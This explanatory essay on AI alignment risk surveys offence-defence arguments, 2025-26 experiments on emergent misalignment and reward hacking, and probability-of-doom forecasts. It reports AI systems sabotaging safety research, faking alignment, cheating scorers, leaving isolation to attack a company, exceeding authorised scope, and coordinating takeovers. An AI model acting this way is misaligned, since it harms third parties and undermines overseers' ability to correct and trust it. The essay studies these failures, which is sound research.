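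The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that at some level of technology, civilisation will be devastated by default. Barak rejects it. He expects aligned superintelligent systems to discover dangerous technologies before unaligned ones do, which would give people time to prepare. He also argues that very large attacks are disproportionately hard to carry out, and that the COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly governments can impose harsh measures. A reader objected that the number of people one malicious person can kill seems to rise as technology advances. Barak's first argument works against this objection only if people have enough time to build a defence, and there may be no defence against some technologies.

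Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. He argues that good AI systems could fail to stop bad ones because attack is easier than defence, because the good systems lack resources, or because people don't trust them enough to let them act. He thinks the only workable options may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or defending the world with friendly systems that aren't corrigible. Getting the values of non-corrigible systems right from the start would matter more, because people couldn't count on correcting them later.

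Collusion is a separate danger, because an AI that people count as a defender might change sides. Suppose that 90% of AI computing power works for defenders and 10% for attackers, and that defenders need three times as much as attackers to keep order. They start with nine times as much, but if a sixth of the defending systems switch sides, the split becomes 75 to 25, and the defenders have only just enough. If the defenders are all copies of one model, a single flaw could make them all switch together. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems no more capable than humans could come to outnumber us and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against us.

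A misaligned AI might also act before it has a good chance of winning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects developers to shut it down may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It could also overestimate its chances. An AI that will be replaced in a few months would lose its chance by waiting, which weakens the argument that hidden goals would stay hidden until a takeover was likely to work. If people can contain a failed attempt, it gives them a clear warning and a chance to correct the next model. But suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and any success is irreversible. If 20 successive models tried and developers learned nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 18%.

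## What language models of 2025 and 2026 show

A failed attempt is a useful warning only if developers can work out what went wrong and whether their fix removed the cause. Experiments on language models now offer some evidence about this by measuring how far a narrow error in training can spread and how much work it takes to reverse. Other results bear on whether failures look more like accidents or like a search for ways around the rules.

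### Narrow errors that spread

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training finished models further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for a Python program with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. After this training, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

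According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about 20% of the time. The figure rose to 65% when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

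In two control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The flaws in the code therefore can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the user's request matters because it gives an innocent explanation for the code. Without one, the most likely explanation is that the assistant means harm.

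The error in this training was narrow but not small, because every example contained it. Consistent errors were also the dangerous kind for the diamond-making AI, which could learn the wrong value from a few photographs that always fooled people.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found the same spread after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. GPT-4o trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made the reasoning model o3-mini misaligned. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, the researchers suspect that training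 strengthens something the model has already learned.

They found a candidate for this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate patterns, or features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models removed much of their misalignment. They propose that a model learns many characters from human writing, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

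*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment in 17% to 35% of answers across several models and subjects. Bad training data strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role play, and weakened those for refusal and empathy. However, most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment.

Errors in these models aren't independent, unlike those in the toy calculation with 20 details. One narrow error can make many behaviours worse. But if behaviours depend on a shared idea of what sort of character the assistant is, a single correction might also improve many of them.

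Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a little further training could largely reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. They took GPT-4o after its training on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on about 120 secure ones, a fiftieth as many. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead, which had nothing to do with code, lowered the rate to 0.5%. In a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours didn't quite return to their original level, and the researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

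They also mixed good and bad examples to see how much bad data it takes to misalign a model. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it took about three quarters. These aren't safe limits, because the feature linked to dubious characters was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the models still passed every test.

### Repairs that hide the problem

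Passing those tests may mean less than it seems to. Dubiński and colleagues applied several remedies and then added cues resembling the bad training data to the test questions. For example, they told the model to format its answer as Python code, or changed a question about a boring road trip to one about a boring fishing trip.

| Training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
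|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | up to 8.7% on one question |

The third row qualifies one of the original control experiments. Training on requested insecure code did make GPT-4.1 misaligned, but only when a question came with an educational framing like the one in training. (GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.)

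The second row is more encouraging. Retraining removed most of the problem, leaving a rate of well under 1% even with the cue. But Dubiński and colleagues knew what the bad data looked like and could guess which cues to try. A developer who doesn't know that a training set contains bad examples lacks that advantage.

Their standard test consists of eight questions with 100 answers each. Suppose a cue appears in one in a thousand real conversations, and the model misbehaves in a quarter of those. A sample of 800 answers drawn at random from real use would contain no bad answers about 82% of the time. A service with a million conversations a day would still produce about 250 bad answers daily.

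Mixing in good data can therefore make misconduct rarer, but when the cue appears, the misconduct is as broad as before. This may be a large improvement for an ordinary chatbot, but how much it helps with a system that could do irreversible harm depends on whether anything, including the system's own search, is likely to produce the cue.

### From cheating to wider misconduct

Developers rarely train a model on insecure code deliberately, but they often reward cheating by accident. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable scoring. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to be better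 aligned than they were.

Ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations eliminated misalignment in similar conversations. But on some tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

A remedy called inoculation prompting worked much better, reducing the wider misalignment by 75–90%. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer counts as bad behaviour, so it affects the model's other behaviour less. This resembles the control in which users asked for insecure code. Anthropic has started using inoculation prompting to train Claude.

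In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was rewarded. They then measured misconduct with simulated conversations and two office scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and another where it could gain influence by framing a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misalignment, depending on the training run. Models trained with inoculation prompting also cheated, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

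Jose and Stastny also tested whether developers could get this benefit in advance, without changing the later training. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training tasks. The model appeared to accept this view, expressing it in related contexts, defending it in debate and approving of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents.

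A short instruction at the right moment thus helped, while roughly 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents apparently did harm. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct that they were meant to break. Documents did steer later behaviour predictably when they created a new association instead of contradicting an old one. Developers may therefore be able to control how an error spreads, but a model's statements about the error are a poor guide to whether they have succeeded.

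The evidence on cheating is also more mixed than the evidence on bad advice. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it didn't become broadly misaligned.

Inoculation can leave hidden cues behind too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made the wrong answers acceptable. When they later repeated the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on answers it had written itself, and 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate for a different model. Anthropic's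 training used both reasoning and the model's own answers, which may explain its better results, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

### Repairs found by AI

If repairs are this sensitive to details, developers will need to try many of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. It covered ten failures: agreeing with users' mistakes, complying with jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, deceiving people, inventing facts, social bias, violating privacy, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

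For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and apply it to a small open model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator then measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five tests. The agents' objective was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is

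(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4.

A method scored zero overall if it made no progress on one of the tests, so an agent couldn't succeed by sacrificing one test for the others. Methods also failed if they clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Using several tests mattered because when agents optimised for just one, the improvement didn't generalise, as one would expect of a proxy that leaves something out.

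With several tests, the agents' improvements did generalise. For each of the ten failures, their highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further study still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the failures in audits, where another AI system holds a conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour.

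The agents also did better than people in a rough comparison. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Even so, a model repaired many known faults in a stronger one, which is necessary if each generation of models is to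 help align the next.

A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. If random variation in a score has a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten identical submissions will be about three points above the average, with no improvement in the model. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

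They also left several harder cases untested. They don't know whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some failures may appear only during days of independent work, where each experiment takes too long for agents to try hundreds of ideas. The agents also have nothing to optimise when nobody has written a test for a failure.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that this last problem could lead developers to believe wrongly that the next system is aligned, even if no agent sabotages the research. Some of the work needs judgement that is hard to check, so agents could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither they nor people notice. Jeremy Gillen's shipbuilders face a similar problem, because repairing ships faster on the lake won't show them what will break in the ocean.

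### Accidents or wrong goals?

Errors that nobody notices are less dangerous if they point in a different direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

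Bias is the error that a model's attempts have in common, and variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, its error is all bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its "error-incoherence".

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were also less consistent, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't fully explain the pattern.

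Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

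Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would help defenders, because they can reduce random errors by combining several attempts. In one experiment, averaging the answers from E attempts divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. Christiano's plan to make agents more reliable by voting depends on the same effect. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

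The paper attracted strong criticism. RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that it needn't be reassuring when variance makes up a large share of a model's error, since that share doesn't show how large the errors are. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.04, while a new one has 0.01 and 0.03. Variance's share of the error rises from 20% to 75%, yet the new model is more accurate and more consistent.

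*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length. For many questions, a short argument may support only a few of the possible answers, while a long one can support more. If so, longer reasoning would go with more varied answers because of the questions themselves, whichever model answered them.

In the discussion of RobertM's essay, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Another apologised for a hastily written blog summary but defended the paper. He would still prefer a model whose errors were mostly variance, because a wrong goal would be less likely to persist across copies or over time. He also trusted measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems.

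RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away AI systems that deceive their developers. The researcher replied that such a system would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This does fit the definition of bias, but a science question gives a model little reason to deceive anyone, so these tests are weak evidence about how often models would deceive people when they had something to gain.

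The paper notes an exception. If developers specify the wrong objective, a more capable model will pursue it more accurately, and the error from the objective will remain as the others shrink. The paper therefore argues that its results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals more important. It agrees with the exactness view that better optimisation doesn't correct a wrong objective.

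### Agents that left their task

An incident in July 2026 looked much less like random accidents. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. In a separate investigation that August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

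This is a good example of an adversarial optimiser without any evident malice. The agents were looking for information about the measure they would be judged by, and they went outside their task in searching for it. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company, and they apparently had no quarrel with it.

Purely random errors would have sent the agents in different directions, but 700 of them worked on the same attack. This suggests a shared tendency, though perhaps a few agents began it and the others followed. Either possibility weakens a defence that relies on many copies of a model to check one another, because their failures may not be independent.

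People discovered, stopped and investigated the attack, and the harm was recoverable. On the contest view, that counts as a partial success. But the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July, which is far too slow for an error that does its damage within two days.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), citing a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the scope that people had authorised. This second-hand account of a company's private tests is weaker evidence than the two investigations of the July attack. If the account is accurate, OpenAI found a serious fault before releasing the model, which is what people who rely on repeated correction hope developers will do.

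The kind of fault is more worrying, because a model that exceeds its authority has failed at something that should be easier than having exact human values. Staying within an authorised scope is close to Carlsmith's modest standard for safe motivations.

### "On easy mode"

People who know this evidence well still disagree about what to expect from stronger systems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He argues that models learn to understand human values fairly well from human writing. He also thinks developers can learn from repeated failures, because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage.

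The fine-tuning experiments support the first part of his case. A model that has learned what a helpful assistant is like needs few examples to return to that role. But it has also learned what a villain is like from the same writing, and a narrow error can push it towards that role instead. Knowing human values therefore makes it possible for the model to take on a good character, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

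Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, also sees an advantage in improving safeguards along with each new model. But he says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has been able to try. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says the basic methods for using AI to oversee stronger AI have worked better than he expected, though he thinks a lot will break down once models are far beyond human ability.

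This objection also applies to the discouraging evidence. A more capable model might treat a few insecure programs as errors in its training data, without generalising from them to its own character. The July attack involved particular models in an unusual test, and later models may be better at recognising the limits of their task.

However, the reassuring results depend more on human oversight than the alarming ones do. The repairs worked because researchers could recognise bad answers, write tests for them and retrain models that didn't resist. Each of these steps could become harder as models become more capable. Narrow errors can spread whether or not anyone recognises them, and a model that can search further has more ways to stray from its task.

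## How the two views enter forecasts

People with the same evidence about AI can give very different probabilities of disaster, partly because they set up the calculation differently. Suppose five independent questions will decide whether advanced AI goes well, and a forecaster who knows nothing about them gives each an even chance of turning out well. If disaster requires all five to turn out badly, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival requires all five to turn out well, the probability of disaster is about 97%, even though the forecaster is just as ignorant as in the first case.

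The exactness view suggests the second calculation because it treats success as a list of requirements. The contest view often suggests the first because, in that view, ruin requires a serious flaw, something that finds it, defenders who fail to contain the result, and damage that nobody can undo.

### Six steps to disaster

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats disaster as the outcome that needs many steps. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

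| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
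| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so the estimate isn't the probability that everyone dies. Carlsmith called his numbers unstable, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities is enough to raise the original estimate to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 2%.

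Someone who thinks that small errors in an AI's motives are usually fatal would put the third premise far above 40%. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system with no tendency at all towards unintended power-seeking. But the premise concerns only the inputs a system would meet under whatever limits and monitoring people impose, and he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a great deal.

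The next two premises describe a contest between people and AI systems. Carlsmith expected weaker systems to give warnings, so the fourth premise holds only if people respond badly to them. He thought people might still regain control after a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. One reviewer of the report expected correction to be much easier than Carlsmith did, and thought the argument depends on either many systems deceiving people together for a long time or a very sudden jump in capability.

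The first premise is about timing. Someone who is certain that such systems will be possible by 2070 but accepts Carlsmith's other numbers gets 8% instead of 5% without believing that alignment is any harder.

Carlsmith's product is also a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind, because some of them could happen even if not every premise is true. For example, developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

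### Many ways to fail

Nate Soares puts the probability of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes above 90%. Some people thought his forecast depended on an unlikely series of events leading to catastrophe. He answered that survival is the narrow target and most paths miss it.

He lists many things that have to go right. At least one leading organisation needs a workable plan for using AGI to prevent disaster, and enough time to align its AGI before a rival builds one. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of this work without an AGI to study. The organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking.

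Soares acknowledges that multiplying the probabilities on such a list as if the items were independent would exaggerate the danger. A world competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. Suppose that ten things must all go right for humanity to survive, and that there is a 20% chance the world is competent. Each thing has a 95% chance of going right in a competent world and a 40% chance otherwise, which averages to 51%. If the ten were independent, the chance of survival would be about 0.1%. Because they all depend on the world's competence, it is about 12%, and nearly all of that comes from the case in which the world is competent.

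The chance of competence therefore matters more than the length of the list. Soares thinks this chance is low, and cites the US government's poor handling of COVID-19. He allows that an excellent technical solution could make up for a badly run organisation, and that people might avoid the problem, for instance by making accurate computer copies of human brains before AGI.

A commenter objected that Soares had left out the premise that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity. This is roughly Carlsmith's fifth premise, and raising its probability from 40% to 100% would increase his overall estimate from 5% to 13%. Someone who shared Soares's view replied that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution and should be easy to surpass. Their example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook 2,500 years of human thought about Go after roughly 72 hours of playing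 against itself. But amateurs who learned the weakness of KataGo, another superhuman Go program, could beat it, so greater ability doesn't guarantee victory in every contest.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one danger may increase another. Letting only governments and trusted companies use the best models could prevent misuse, but it would concentrate power. If it cut the risk of a misuse disaster from 10% to 5% but raised the risk of disaster from concentrated power from 5% to 10%, people would be no safer overall.

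### The trouble with multiplying stages

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should make forecasts by multiplying the probabilities of stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican nominee. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

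The low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, but the probabilities for the later stages probably weren't. If Trump had already won four stages, Silver's original picture of the race was likely wrong, and Trump's chances at the next stage were better than that picture suggested. Forecasters may know they should take earlier stages into account, yet still adjust too little when they are only imagining that those stages have been won. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Some stages may also be unnecessary, like the convention fight Silver listed as the sixth, which Trump never had to win.

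Carlsmith knew about this objection. He restated his argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. He pointed out that when a forecast has very few premises, it can be easy to overlook how many things have to happen. Multiplying the probabilities is also mathematically correct if each one is conditional on the earlier stages having occurred.

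*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone can make a disaster look too likely by listing many routes to it and overestimating each one a little, so a long list of dangers deserves the same suspicion as a long list of stages. With ten independent routes at 10% each, the chance of at least one disaster is 65%, but if the correct figure for each is 5%, it is 40%.

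### The bottom of the curve

Yudkowsky prefers to think of a difficult project's prospects as odds. His 2017 MIRI dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, concerns a company building drones to trade goods in countries with poor markets. The company plans to start thinking about security once it has a working prototype. Coral, a security expert, puts the odds against a secure product at 1,000,000 to 1. She thinks tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance of success.

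The curve in the title is S-shaped. If p is the chance of success, its log-odds x are

x = ln(p / (1 − p)), so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Multiplying the odds of success by five always adds ln 5 ≈ 1.6 to x. How much p rises depends on its starting value.

| Chance before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | −13.8 | −12.2 | 0.0005% |
| 1% | −4.6 | −3.0 | 4.8% |
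| 15% | −1.7 | −0.1 | 47% |
| 50% | 0 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 4.6 | 99% |

Coral thinks a project with a 15% chance of success is well worth improving, but one with a one-in-a-million chance is not worth the effort. Small gains from a very low starting chance can still matter if others follow. Seven fivefold improvements in the odds would give the drone company about a 7% chance of success, and an eighth would raise it to 28%. Coral is pessimistic because she doesn't expect the company's leader to accept the necessary changes. The gain in the last row, from 95% to 99%, is also easy to underrate, because it removes almost four fifths of the remaining risk.

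The curve doesn't show where AI developers start. Coral puts the drone company so low partly for reasons of care and competition. She says people have to build security into the whole system from the start, which adds at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less. A competitor might make the leader hurry and reduce his chances tenfold.

*Success without dignity* disagrees with Yudkowsky about the starting point. It argues that people have a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the research fields devoted to the danger neither grow nor produce any very surprising insights. If so, the problem may be near the middle of the curve, where modest extra care helps a lot.

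### Which disaster?

A probability of "doom" means little unless the forecaster says what counts as doom. In 2023, Paul Christiano gave separate estimates for several events. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build ones that share their values or care a lot about helping them. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's estimate |
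|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover later, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| They die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| They die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

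The last figure is easy to misquote because it combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as creating a lasting dystopia. AI takeover accounts for less than half of it, and more than half involves no mass death within the ten years.

Christiano thinks many people could survive an AI takeover, mainly because AI systems too badly aligned to leave people in charge might still care about humans a little. How exact alignment must be therefore depends on whether we want to prevent a takeover or only the deaths it could cause. One reader asked whether anyone had studied how precise alignment needs to be for a good result, and considered the question relatively neglected.

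These estimates take into account people's efforts to avoid takeover. Christiano thought his 15% would be more like 50% if nobody tried, though he wasn't sure "no effort" had a clear meaning. A commenter put the risk above 95% if people's efforts to control AI were ineffective. Christiano said he had very little idea how serious the technical problem would be. He warned readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

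### Where Christiano and Alfour disagree

In December 2022, Christiano discussed the reasons for such differences with Gabriel Alfour of the alignment organisation Conjecture. Christiano expected AI developers to put 5–50% of their investment into alignment, while Alfour expected 1–5%. They may have been counting different things, because Alfour was mainly worried that the money wouldn't go to useful work. Christiano expected concern about risk to delay development by three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ends badly.

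They also disagreed about whether researchers can tell if they are making progress. Alfour thought the central ideas in alignment were too abstract to test well, and that methods would fail outside the laboratory. For example, a model might store information on the Internet, where tools for inspecting its network would miss it. Christiano replied that researchers could look for many such failures in weaker models. If deceptive AI turned out to be a problem, he thought researchers had a better than even chance of being able to study it this way.

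One of Christiano's proposals was to have one AI judge another's plans. Alfour doubted that the judge could handle plans more dangerous than any in its training. Christiano asked why the planner's skill would carry over to new situations but not the judge's, since both learn from the same data. If their abilities grow together, the judge doesn't need to be perfect, but if the plans are dangerous enough, even a brief gap between them could be fatal. Alfour also worried that the two AIs and their tools could form a larger system with aims that neither AI had.

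They also disagreed about warnings. Christiano thought the leading companies would take it seriously if a model in a laboratory behaved well until it could disable its overseer, and then did so. Alfour expected people to find laboratory results unconvincing, and expected dangerous systems outside the laboratory to wait until they were powerful enough to succeed.

### Changes of mind in 2026

In January 2026, David Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer. Dalrymple was then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. He thinks current models are better aligned than he had expected, and he is optimistic about using AI to oversee stronger AI.

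The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a later podcast episode, reports that Dalrymple's "p(doom)" fell from 70-something percent in 2022 to under 5%. It doesn't define doom, so this may not be an update of the extinction estimate. The figures come from an introduction written by Claude Fable 5, an AI model that Dalrymple praises, and the introduction acknowledges this conflict of interest.

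Dalrymple has long questioned new models to see whether they are becoming wise, and he began to think so with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. He warns people not to change their minds just because he is convinced, since he can't pass his evidence on to them. He also believes in moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If capable minds tend to discover moral truths and act on them, developers don't have to align AI so exactly. Carlsmith rejected this reason for optimism in 2021, pointing out that an AI designed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

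Dalrymple hopes for a coalition of aligned AI systems that can prove things to one another. He isn't relying on developers to slow down, because he thinks a general slowdown stopped being realistic when China set out to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch maker of advanced chip-making machines. He also thinks biological humans will inevitably lose power gradually, and that this isn't necessarily bad. Someone who counted that loss as doom could agree with all his predictions and still give a far higher probability of doom.

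Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, moved in the opposite direction, raising his estimate from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year. He had become more sceptical of moral realism, and he had seen increasingly intelligent models hack into other organisations' databases and send other AI systems secret messages, even though they described such actions as wrong. Robins calls this behaviour fairly weak evidence, but it bears directly on whether greater intelligence makes an AI behave better, which also matters to Dalrymple's case.

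Jan Leike's assessment, as Transformer reports it, is that a solvable problem isn't solved until people do the work. It doesn't include a number. Ryan Greenblatt thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments coordinated and developers invested heavily in safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks safe AI is possible, but doesn't expect companies to build it without regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. These figures can't be ranked from optimistic to pessimistic, because they concern different events and assume different amounts of effort.

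Forecasters' surroundings may influence them too. Carlsmith noted that most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it. The reverse may be true at AI companies, if people who are pessimistic about alignment rarely reach senior positions there.

### Too hard or too late?

Someone can become more optimistic about the technical problem and still expect that it won't be solved in time. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that alignment probably needs more work than the steam engine but less than the Apollo programme. Its author has lowered their estimate of the risk, mainly because of what language models have turned out to be like, but guesses that researchers have finished only 10–20% of the work and, at the current rate, won't finish the rest in time.

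Suppose researchers have done 15% of the work. If the completed total grows by 25% a year, they need another eight and a half years, but if it grows by 60% a year, they need about four. The essay proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time. Either change could determine whether people solve alignment before they need the solution, even though the problem would be no easier.

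The stakes also rise as AI becomes more capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match these stakes. If the failure rate halved each year while the harm from each failure tripled, the expected harm would grow by 50% a year, even if use stayed constant.

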